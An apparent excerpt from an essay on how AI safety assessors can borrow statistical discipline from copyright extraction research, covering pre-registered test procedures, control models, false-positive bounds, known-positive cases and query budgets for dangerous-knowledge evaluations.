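Although the two fields need different measurements, safety assessors could adopt much of the discipline of extraction research. Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by five things: the model, how it selects tokens, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule for interpreting the score. The tester has to fix all five before looking at the results, because otherwise they could try many prompts or thresholds and report only the combination that gives the desired answer. A claim that a model "can't provide" dangerous information is hard to assess without the same details. The tester also needs to specify the user's skills, the available tools and whether anyone may fine-tune the model.

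Copyright researchers run controls with texts the model was not trained on. Safety assessors can run controls with models that were not trained on the relevant documents, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Without that comparison, an assessor could mistake good guessing for dangerous knowledge.

Cooper and colleagues also show that with N unseen passages as controls, the lowest false-positive rate their test can guarantee is 1 in N + 1, so 100 controls can't support a rate below about 1 per cent. The guarantee applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1 per cent should expect about ten false positives. An assessor who tries hundreds of questions and reports the most alarming answer has the same problem.

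But these controls only limit false alarms. To estimate how often a test misses dangerous knowledge, an assessor also needs models known to have it. If the test detects the knowledge in all 60 of 60 independent cases, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar cases. This is little evidence about models whose knowledge is hidden in other ways, so the known cases have to include models that refuse to answer and models that developers have tried to make unlearn the knowledge.

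A query budget makes a negative result more precise. If 100,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.003 per cent. The right budget depends on who might make the attempts. Lemley and Cooper doubt that ordinary users would make 1,000 attempts to get a passage they could find elsewhere, so a copyright court might reasonably set a low limit. Someone trying to build a weapon may be far more persistent. The bound also applies only to the prompt and settings tested, and changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model could make success much more likely.
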